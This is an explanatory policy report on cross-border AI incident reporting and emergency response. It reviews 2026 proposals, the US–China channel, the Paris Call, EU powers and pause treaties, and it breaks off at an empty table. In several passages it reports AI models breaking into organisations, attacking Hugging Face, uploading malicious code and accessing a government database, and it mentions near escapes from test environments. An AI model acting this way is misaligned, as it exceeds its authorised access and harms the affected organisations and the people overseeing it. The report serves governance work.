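In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel, at levels too low to endanger people there. French and German scientists placed the likely source in or near the southern Urals. Russia denied that any of its nuclear sites was responsible, and no government notified the IAEA of an accident that could explain the cloud. The convention gave other countries no way to inspect a suspected site. A government that admitted the leak could still have argued that it was too small to matter abroad and so did not have to be reported.

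The convention addresses part of this problem. If a country without nuclear activities borders a nuclear state that has not joined the convention, it can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system.

WHO can act on reports from journalists, scientists or other governments, but must first try to verify them with the country concerned. That country has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If it refuses WHO's help and the risk is great enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows. Before 2024, the regulations allowed WHO to do this but did not recommend it.

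But WHO cannot send investigators without permission. Its staff agreed with the Chinese authorities on 15 January 2020 to visit Wuhan and arrived on 20 January, three weeks after WHO had learned of the outbreak. Helen Clark, who co-chaired the panel, argued that "sensitivities about sovereignty" should not delay a warning about a new pathogen, according to PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*.

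The health regulations do not impose fines either, and arbitration is compulsory only for states that have agreed to it. A committee that governments created in 2024 to improve compliance must work in a "non-punitive" way. This is sensible because a government that reports honestly may already lose tourists and exports, and punishing late reports could encourage some governments to conceal an outbreak altogether. But without penalties, a government deciding whether to stay silent mainly has to consider how likely others are to find out.

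### How far the comparison with AI holds

Other countries are much less likely to find out about a dangerous AI model than about a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak. Radiation from Chernobyl reached Swedish detectors, and an infected traveller carried the coronavirus to Thailand. If an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, no instrument in another country would detect that ability.

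Incidents are sometimes visible from outside, as the attack on Hugging Face was, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. Giving an international AI body WHO's power to follow up outside reports would help with some break-ins. To learn about dangerous capabilities or stolen weights, the body would need people inside the companies, such as inspectors or legally protected whistleblowers.

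A company is usually the first to know about an AI incident, but this matters less because private companies own many nuclear reactors too. The 1986 convention makes each government responsible for reporting accidents involving any person or company under its jurisdiction, and leaves it to national law to make the operator tell the government. For AI, the reporting chain from company to national government is only partly in place. California's emergency office, for example, does not have to pass developers' reports on to the federal government, the only body that could carry out an American treaty duty to warn other countries.

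Deciding which state should report an AI incident is harder. The health regulations require each state to report events within its own territory. But a Californian company's model might run on servers in Ireland and help someone in Brazil attack a bank in Kenya, and each of the four governments could reasonably expect another to report the attack. The nuclear convention's wording, "jurisdiction or control", would at least point to the United States, the developer's home country. Kenya could report as well, much as states must tell WHO when they find that a traveller has brought in a dangerous disease.

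The nuclear comparison is also weaker because model weights can be copied. Radioactive material disperses and decays, while each copy of a stolen model works as well as the original. A virus is a closer match because it also multiplies, but doctors can detect it because it makes people ill. A thief could keep a stolen model on a private server for a year without anyone noticing, and closing borders would not stop copies from spreading.

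After a nuclear accident, a government can use the wind to work out which neighbours are at risk, but stolen model weights may put every country at risk. The warning would therefore have to go to all of them or to a central body that passes it on. A detailed public warning could also show criminals which safeguard had failed. WHO's practice of first receiving reports in confidence would suit AI well, provided that confidentiality did not delay warnings as it did in January 2020.

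The health regulations' four questions could be adapted for AI incidents. Mythos 5's upload of malicious code to a public software library was unexpected, and there was a clear risk of international spread because programmers in any country could have downloaded the software. Officials might disagree about whether the upload was serious, but a two-out-of-four rule would still have required the American government to notify other countries or a central body, even though nobody was hurt and California's law probably did not require a report.

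The same rule could produce too many reports, however, because every new trick for getting round a model's safeguards is unexpected and can be used anywhere. Governments could require a serious impact in every case, or they could accept the extra reports and give the receiving body enough staff to sort them. WHO can work with a low threshold for notification because it decides separately whether to declare an emergency.

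Judgement also works better when people can check it against a shared measurement. Physicists agree on how to measure a radiation dose, and Chinese scientists had developed a laboratory test for the coronavirus by 10 January 2020, ten days after WHO heard of the outbreak. No equivalent test exists for dangerous AI capabilities, so two governments with the same evidence could honestly disagree about whether they had to report a model.

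The procedure for amending the health regulations would be useful for AI too. Governments could revise the list of reportable events, and the new version would bind every member that did not object within a set time. This avoids waiting years for each parliament to ratify a change, although under WHO's current rules an amendment still takes effect only 12 months after formal notice. The procedure also cannot bind a country that objects, as happened when the United States rejected the 2024 amendments.

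## Proposals for an international duty to report

Outside the European Union, no law or treaty specifically obliges one government to warn another about an AI incident. Researchers and company executives have proposed ways to fill this gap, ranging from a treaty open to all states to a direct line between Washington and Beijing. In autumn 2026, governments took up two weak versions, neither of which obliges anyone to report anything. The United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, and a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

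People often use "reporting" loosely in these debates. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. Much of what governments have agreed internationally is information sharing, even where the headlines describe it as incident reporting.

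### A framework convention with a reporting protocol

The most ambitious proposal is a framework convention, a treaty in which states agree on general aims, institutions and procedures, then add detailed duties in separate protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to little more than research and cooperation, but two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

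José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas argue for a framework convention on AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. They prefer a hybrid that combines a wide scope with specific obligations wherever states already agree. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a similar convention in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), covering both AI's global risks and the sharing of its benefits. Including benefits could attract countries with no frontier developers, which otherwise have little to gain from a treaty about other countries' laboratories.

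A reporting protocol could list the events that governments must report and give each government a contact point, much as the nuclear and health treaties do. It could also set a deadline. The ozone treaties provide a model for updating thresholds that go out of date. If members of the Montreal Protocol fail to reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers with a two-thirds vote, and the result binds even those who voted against it. An AI protocol could use the same procedure to lower a compute threshold or shorten a deadline. But few governments are likely to give up that much control over AI, and the United States has rejected much milder arrangements.

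The two-step design also lets a government join the convention and refuse the protocol. The United States ratified the UN's climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which added binding emissions targets five years later. If the United States and China joined an AI convention but stayed out of its reporting protocol, the treaty would look universal, but the reporting duty would miss most of the world's frontier developers. Villalobos and Maas's hybrid would reduce this risk, because the convention itself could include a basic duty to notify. Governments would then have to agree on that duty, the hardest question, before anyone signed.

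### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France convened a UN Security Council meeting on frontier AI on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A cross-border reporting duty would cover events like this, where an American company's system accesses a foreign government's records.

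Four invited speakers each asked for some form of reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

- **Yoshua Bengio**, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism.
- **Sam Altman**, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities.
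- **Dario Amodei** of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents "significant to global security", together with common tests and ways for states to verify each other's commitments.
- **Clément Delangue**, whose company Hugging Face had suffered the attack by OpenAI's models in July, suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

Bengio's request has to come first because the other three depend on it. Nobody can classify incidents quickly, or decide which ones matter to global security, before agreeing on what an incident is. Amodei's wording is also much narrower than it may sound. Anthropic's models broke into several organisations in 2026, but a government could reasonably conclude that none of those break-ins was significant to global security.

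Delangue's proposal goes furthest. A trace would let outsiders check a company's explanation of an incident, which matters because Anthropic substantially revised its explanation within two months. But a full trace of a cyberattack may contain working attack code and stolen passwords, so a rule requiring traces would need to specify who could read them.

Altman and Amodei's requests are more credible because the duties they asked for would fall on their own companies. But in Xinhua's account, none of the four speakers specified a deadline, a recipient or a penalty.

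The governments disagreed about whether international rules were desirable. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, urged countries to write common rules within the UN. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to the Chinese-language report by Shang and Tan (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

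The Security Council is an attractive forum because its decisions can bind every UN member, including countries that would never ratify an AI treaty. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. Two of them oppose international control, so the Council is unlikely to require reporting soon. The September meeting was a briefing and created no duties.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

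Two days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Kratsios's government agreed to a narrower arrangement with China. The two countries would hold regular talks on AI and create what both called a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xi and Donald Trump had already discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House referring to "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council referring to "AI incidents". The difference is only in vocabulary, since SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The larger problem is that neither statement defines an incident. In the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) called the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page account of the summit "light on details".

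Before the leaders met, economic officials had discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

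Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* of the talks attributes this kind of gap partly to fragmented bureaucracies. It warns that support from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action.

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had already proposed a design for such a channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They started from the failures of existing hotlines. Calls on the telephone link between the two defence ministries require 48 hours' notice. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan.

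Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the AI channel between the United States and China, because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations sour. The State Department could lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with frontier developers. The Chinese foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. Officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies, so each side would know whom to call and whether the other responds.

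The proposed definition of an incident is narrow. It covers a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour only if it endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". If criminals stole an American model's weights and used copies to attack hospitals in both countries, that would clearly qualify. Mythos 5's upload of malicious software, which 15 systems ran, probably would not. The channel would also exclude accusations about who was behind an attack, and attacks that one government clearly directed at the other would be handled elsewhere.

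A shorter, undated paper, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, has what nearly all the other proposals lack, which is numbers. Governments should report an incident if an AI system causes any of the following:

- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses above $200,000
- a serious breach of critical infrastructure, or its disruption for over an hour

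The report would be due within 48 hours and would briefly describe the model, the failure, whether anyone had contained it, its effects and the next steps. An official could apply most of these rules in a few minutes, but the numerical thresholds would produce odd results. A chatbot that helped a swindler take $250,000 from a pensioner would qualify, while a robot that killed one factory worker would not, unless the financial losses were large enough. The 48 hours would also start at the incident rather than at its discovery. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its break-in of January 2026, so it would have missed the deadline by months.

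A joint group of developers from both countries would review the reports. They would bring expertise, but companies would be describing their worst failures to competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's promise of confidentiality. A small group of government engineers would be a better choice.

Both designs are voluntary for much the same reason. The US and Chinese governments do not trust each other, and either could treat an enforceable duty as a concession that deserves something in return. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, asked for even less, a "non-negotiated exchange" of good technical practice that left out export controls and access to American models. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, cited a more encouraging precedent, the talks about safety at sea that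 the two armed forces have long held under a maritime agreement. Experience with such mechanisms suggests that they last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical.

The exchange may be uneven, though. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones, but none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information about novel risks. The review covered only public disclosures, and Chinese developers may tell their own government much more. Still, if American officials sent five warnings in a year and received none, they would not know whether Chinese models had caused no incidents or the Chinese government had withheld reports.

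Even an honest government can report only what it knows. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that domestic incident reporting remains underdeveloped in both countries, but think work on the channel should not wait for it to improve. They are probably right, since negotiations take time. But as long as California's emergency office is not required to forward developers' reports to Washington, the US government may have nothing to report through the channel.

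### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is broader than the channel between the United States and China, and it includes companies. Its membership has changed since the evening of the signing. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero, and describes the text as open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list of the following day has nine governments and nine companies:

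| Signatories | Names |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs |

The new list of signatories adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the earlier list. The United Kingdom had refused to sign the Paris Statement in 2025. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have therefore made a promise that the US government has not made.

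The signatories credited several earlier efforts with laying the groundwork, including a meeting on AI in Evian held by the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. They did not mention any reporting commitment from that meeting. Germany, Italy and the United States are the three G7 members missing from the Dutch list.

The passage on reporting opens firmly. Policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and they call rapid alert systems "essential". In the next paragraph, which is much more cautious, the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information. They also recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they could still decide that it would not.

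Suppose OpenAI discovers that one of its models has broken into a Norwegian bank. The Paris Call does not specify whether OpenAI should tell the Norwegian government, the French government or another developer, or how many days "timely" allows. If OpenAI told nobody for six months, other signatories could complain that it had ignored the spirit of the declaration, but they could not cite a missed deadline.

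The Paris Call's signatories did make progress on what to report. The call covers serious incidents involving cybersecurity or the control of AI, as well as "material precursor signals" that point to serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. A precursor signal could be a near miss, such as a model almost escaping its test environment. The 2026 break-ins would fit this description even though nobody was hurt. On this point, the Paris Call is therefore broader than California's law and more useful than anything governments signed at Bletchley or Seoul.

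Developers separately pledged to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The pledge covers training and internal use, where the voluntary frameworks are often weakest. But the signatories did not agree on when a developer must shut a model down, so a developer could build the mechanisms and never use them. The words "within their control" also exclude every copy of a model that runs on somebody else's computers. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish the weights of some of their models, and neither can switch off a copy that a user has downloaded. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that someone will deliberately remove a model's safeguards.

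The promises about testing are more concrete. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they follow through, two governments might eventually compare test results for the same danger. The French and Dutch versions of the text also list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

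CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that the Paris Call had no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also noted that it set no shared risk limits. Both points are fair, since the text contains neither a threshold nor a penalty. A stricter text might have attracted fewer companies, but the signatories left out even easy measures. For example, they could have named a contact point in each government and company without settling the harder disputes about risk.

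### Which proposals would bind anyone

The table applies the same questions to each proposal. "Open" means that its supporters or signatories have not publicly settled the point.

| Proposal | What to report | Who tells whom | How fast | Confidentiality | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with a reporting protocol | Open, for the protocol to define | Governments tell each other or a central body | Open | Open | Would bind states that ratify the protocol |
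| Bengio at the Security Council | Incidents under a common definition | Open | Open | Open | None so far |
| Altman at the Security Council | Incidents, vulnerabilities and threats | Governments, infrastructure operators and experts tell each other | "Rapid" | Secure channels | None so far |
| Amodei at the Security Council | Incidents significant to global security | Open | Open | Open | None so far |
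| Delangue at the Security Council | Full agent traces | Companies tell the wider community | Open | Little, if traces are shared in full | Mandatory in principle, but no law yet |
| US–China channel, as agreed | "AI incidents", undefined | Each government tells the other | "Prompt", according to Bessent | Open | No published duty |
| Elmgren and Koh's design | Events needing an urgent large-scale response | Civilian agencies tell each other | Faster than existing hotlines | Technical facts only | Voluntary |
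| *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | More than one death or serious injury, losses above $200,000, or infrastructure failure | National contact points tell each other | 48 hours | Confidential | Voluntary |
| Paris Call | Serious cyber and control incidents, and precursors | Companies and governments, in any direction | "Timely" | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Political promise |

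Only the framework convention is designed to bind states, and nobody has negotiated one with a reporting protocol. But the governments that signed the Paris Call can act without a treaty. Canada could pass a law requiring any developer that sells a frontier model to Canadians to report serious incidents to a Canadian office, and authorise that office to warn its counterparts in Oslo and London. The law would cover Google and Meta, which did not sign, as well as OpenAI, which did. If all nine governments used the same definition and the same form, they would have a small international reporting system that did not require American or Chinese agreement.

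A binding duty to report can still fail if the wrong events trigger it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* found that current regimes do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that anyone independent investigates them. Californian officials said that the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. An international treaty that copied California's definition would not have required a report either. OpenAI did notify the EU's authorities, but European rules do not require an independent external investigation.

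### Why companies and governments might stay silent

A company that reports an incident may lose customers and face lawsuits, which it might avoid by keeping quiet. Suppose a developer covered by New York's law expects an incident to cost it $20 million in lost sales and legal claims if anyone finds out. The maximum fine for a first failure to report is $1 million, which would bring the total to $21 million if the developer hid the incident and someone exposed it.

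Reporting costs $20 million for certain, so silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure is above about 95%. If the developer puts that chance at 10%, the expected cost of silence is only $2.1 million. A legislature could remove this incentive to stay silent by raising the fine to about $180 million in this example, or by making honest reporting cheaper.

Confidential reporting makes developers less reluctant to report failures, because customers do not hear about every one. Limited immunity could reduce that reluctance further. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator will generally not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly exempt developers from fines for faults they report promptly, while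 keeping the fines for concealment and recklessness.

Suppose these protections cut the cost of reporting from $20 million to $5 million. At a 10% chance of exposure, silence would still be cheaper, with an expected cost of $2.1 million. If employees could safely report their employer and the chance of exposure rose to 30%, the expected cost of silence would be $6.3 million, and the developer would do better to report. In this example, it takes both limited immunity and whistleblower protection to make reporting the cheaper choice.

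Companies that report incidents should be protected from fines, but victims should still be able to claim compensation. If a model deleted a clinic's patient records, full immunity would stop the clinic from suing a developer that reported the incident, so the clinic would have to pay for the repairs itself. Limiting immunity to fines would, however, leave companies with more to lose by reporting. In the Paris Call, policymakers recognised the need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", but they did not propose immunity for companies that report.

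The governments that signed the Paris Call made a firmer promise to whistleblowers, committing to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An engineer at Mistral in Paris could eventually benefit, but it is less clear whether an engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco would, because the United States did not sign. California's law protects some AI company employees when they report to American authorities, but the Paris Call does not establish whether they could safely take the same evidence to a French official.

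Security leaks are harder to deal with, because a useful warning about a cyberattack may contain enough detail for someone to repeat it. Governments could split the report in two. The first part would go out quickly and widely, and would describe the symptoms, the systems at risk and the steps that stop the damage. The second part, with the attack code and the full trace, would go later to a few investigators with secure facilities. This would make it easier to reconcile Delangue's demand for openness with Altman's demand for secure channels, although defenders outside the chosen group would still have to trust the investigators' summary.

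Dividing the report does not fully solve the problem between rivals. If the United States warned China about a flaw that a model had found in water plants' control software, Chinese intelligence could try to use the flaw against American plants before engineers repaired it. American officials would therefore hesitate, perhaps during the hours when the warning mattered most. They could send instructions for isolating the affected equipment without identifying the flaw, but a capable recipient might work it out from the instructions. Elmgren and Koh limit the channel to dangers both governments share, such as theft by criminals or a loss of control. For those incidents, each side has some reason to want the other to respond well, and a warning is easier to justify at home.

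## What should follow an alarm

Governments have never agreed on what they would do together if one of them received a credible warning about a dangerous AI model. Some can act alone. In June 2026 the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and since August the European Commission has had the power to restrict models in the EU. The American government had not published a threshold for its decision, and the EU's rules describe the threshold for restrictions only in general terms. Researchers and a group of governments have proposed joint responses, but each proposal leaves out decisions that officials would have to make within days.

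### What a response protocol has to settle

Suppose a developer tells the American government on a Friday evening that a model it released last week can break into the control systems of water plants in many countries.

Someone has to bring the affected governments together. An AI protocol would need the WHO's rule that the country concerned cannot postpone the meeting. Otherwise, the developer's home government might delay it to protect a valuable company.

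Someone other than the developer also has to check the claim. The developer has the model and the records, but it has a reason to play down the danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent treaty proposals and recommended that public bodies test powerful models with access to some or all of their inner workings. A state institute may get that access only to models from its own country, so other governments would have to accept its findings. The UK's institute has acknowledged that tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a weekend of testing might confirm the danger to the water plants but could not rule it out.

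The governments would then have to choose what to do:

| Measure | What it could achieve | Who can take it now | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn infrastructure operators | Plants disconnect or repair vulnerable equipment | Developers and national cybersecurity agencies | The warning may help attackers find the flaw |
| Restrict access | Only approved users can reach the model | Developers, the Commission within the EU, and the US government through export controls | An approved user may misuse the model or leak access to it |
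| Withdraw the model | Nobody can use it through the developer's service | Developers, the Commission within the EU, and in effect the US government | Copies outside the developer's control keep working |
| Pause training | A model under development gains no new abilities | Mainly developers | Rivals may carry on |

Less disruptive measures should require less evidence. The plants could switch to manual control on Friday night while testers work through the weekend, and the developer could withdraw the model on Sunday if the testers confirm the danger. The protocol would have to specify who can order each step. Participants in an international meeting could recommend a withdrawal, but only a government with legal power over the developer could compel it.

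The measures also need an end. If a restriction lasts until the developer proves that its model is safe, it may last forever, because tests can't prove that. A restriction on an AI model could lapse automatically, as WHO's emergency recommendations do, perhaps after two weeks unless independent testers still found the fault. Officials would then have to justify every extension.

### The American order of June 2026

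On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted Anthropic's statement that the directive contained no specific details of the national security concern.

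Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. In theory, the order still allowed Americans to use them, but the company couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, and some of the people maintaining the models were foreign. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* called the order "tantamount to a blanket ban".

The department had used export controls, which normally limit the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the directive probably went beyond these rules. It seemed to cover potential access to answers the models had not yet produced, but the department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release.

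Nationality is also an odd basis for containing a dangerous model. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept using Mythos 5, but cyber defenders in partner countries could not, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

No published trigger governed the decision. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounted that Trump had earlier delayed an executive order on the voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The version he issued a few weeks later explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the directive imposed exactly what the order had ruled out, and "with even less process" than the voluntary system.

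The White House and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the directive. The White House called it "a last resort" after "a highly credible trusted partner" raised concerns. According to the think tank CEPA, the partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Anthropic said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details, and that nobody had genuinely asked it to cooperate. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Other accounts attribute the directive to Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company, or to its long dispute with the Pentagon over military use.

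The reason for the directive matters to every other developer. If the government feared a particular ability, it should have restricted any rival model with the same ability. If it objected to the Korean deal, no test of a model would have predicted the directive. The directive named two products but no ability, so Google could not have learned from it what might get its own next model blocked. OpenAI limited the release of its most advanced model, citing similar concerns from the White House.

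The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Anthropic announced that it could release Mythos 5 to a limited group. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, and had dropped the licence requirement for them and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The Commerce Department kept Fable 5 blocked until 30 June, when it lifted the remaining restrictions. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

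The directive worked as an emergency stop, since both models were offline within about a day. It shows how much a government can do when the developer is on its territory. But other companies could learn little about safety from it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to consider whether they needed to restrict users by nationality, which would not make any model less dangerous.

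### What the European Commission can order

The AI Act sets out the European Commission's powers, so companies could read them in advance. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses.

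The Act also contains something like a trigger. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and the office can then evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require measures to reduce the risk. The Act sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", even though withdrawal is a harsher step.

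Developers therefore know who can raise the alarm, who tests the model and who decides, but not what test result would make a concern serious. This is still much better than the American directive, because a company can use the published wording to challenge a decision.

The procedure is slow for an emergency. Developers have a right to be heard, and the AI Office may hold talks with them before the Commission orders anything. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the first of the 2026 break-ins in July, and the Commission was still assessing their answers in early December. The Commission's orders also apply only in the EU, so a developer that withdrew a model there could still sell it in Switzerland.

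### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, a group of governments led by Finland and Norway asked for a joint body. Their text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatures from leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

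The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

None of the summit texts had linked a threshold to a collective step, and the link is still weak. The signatories did not name a capability, a deadline for creating the institution, or anything the states should do once they had met. If a model crossed a threshold, the governments could meet, disagree and take no action while still complying with the text.

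The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. That day, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted every country to license frontier developers and bar from its market any that could not meet basic safety requirements. Germany, Canada and Australia could do much of this without an international institution, though they would risk losing access to the best models.

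Britain may yet join such an effort. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Britain and Norway also agreed in November to deepen cooperation on AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

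Scholefield and colleagues proposed a much more detailed arrangement, in which countries would regulate any model trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power. AI safety institutes would set and revise this threshold. Developers of models above it would have to accept audits but would not have to stop their work.

State institutes would test the model at intervals during training, while accredited private firms could check the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, which would make it harder to train a large model in secret. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and Scholefield and colleagues thought it could work only if the United States and China joined.

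They reviewed proposals with compute limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, but did not choose a limit themselves. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so the lowest limit would put models far weaker than today's under international audit.

The standard of proof is a harder problem. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would persuade politicians that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with its help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe, as other high-risk industries must. They accept, however, that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

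The treaty outline combines these approaches but leaves a gap between them. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states must pause development only if the institutes "determine" that it does. Ambiguous results, such as those from Anthropic's biological tests, would satisfy neither condition. The outline also sets no time limit for the institutes' decision and no rule for ending the pause.

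### Coordinated pausing among developers

Companies could stop sooner if they agreed among themselves. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that whenever a developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, the developer should pause certain research and development and tell other developers, who would pause related work. The companies would then study the danger, add safeguards and resume only when they had met agreed safety conditions.

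Alaga and Schuett described four ways to get AI developers to pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, or appoint a single auditor whose findings would bind them all. Alternatively, the law could require them to test and pause. The voluntary version would be the quickest to set up but the easiest to abandon, as companies' treatment of their earlier safety pledges suggests.

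Coordinated pausing has become a less remote idea. White reported in September 2026, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, that major developers had backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Supporting a slower pace is different from coordinated pausing, though, because companies can all support it while disagreeing about which test result should make them stop.

### One alarm, hour by hour

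Suppose an unreleased model in California breaks into a replica of a water plant's control system without human help. Its developer had listed this as a dangerous capability. Similar companies in London and Shanghai are training models of about the same size.

The first column applies if all three countries have joined the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the model is above the treaty's compute limit. The second applies if the Californian and London companies have agreed to pause together but the Shanghai company has not.

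| Time | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Coordinated pausing |
|---|---|---|
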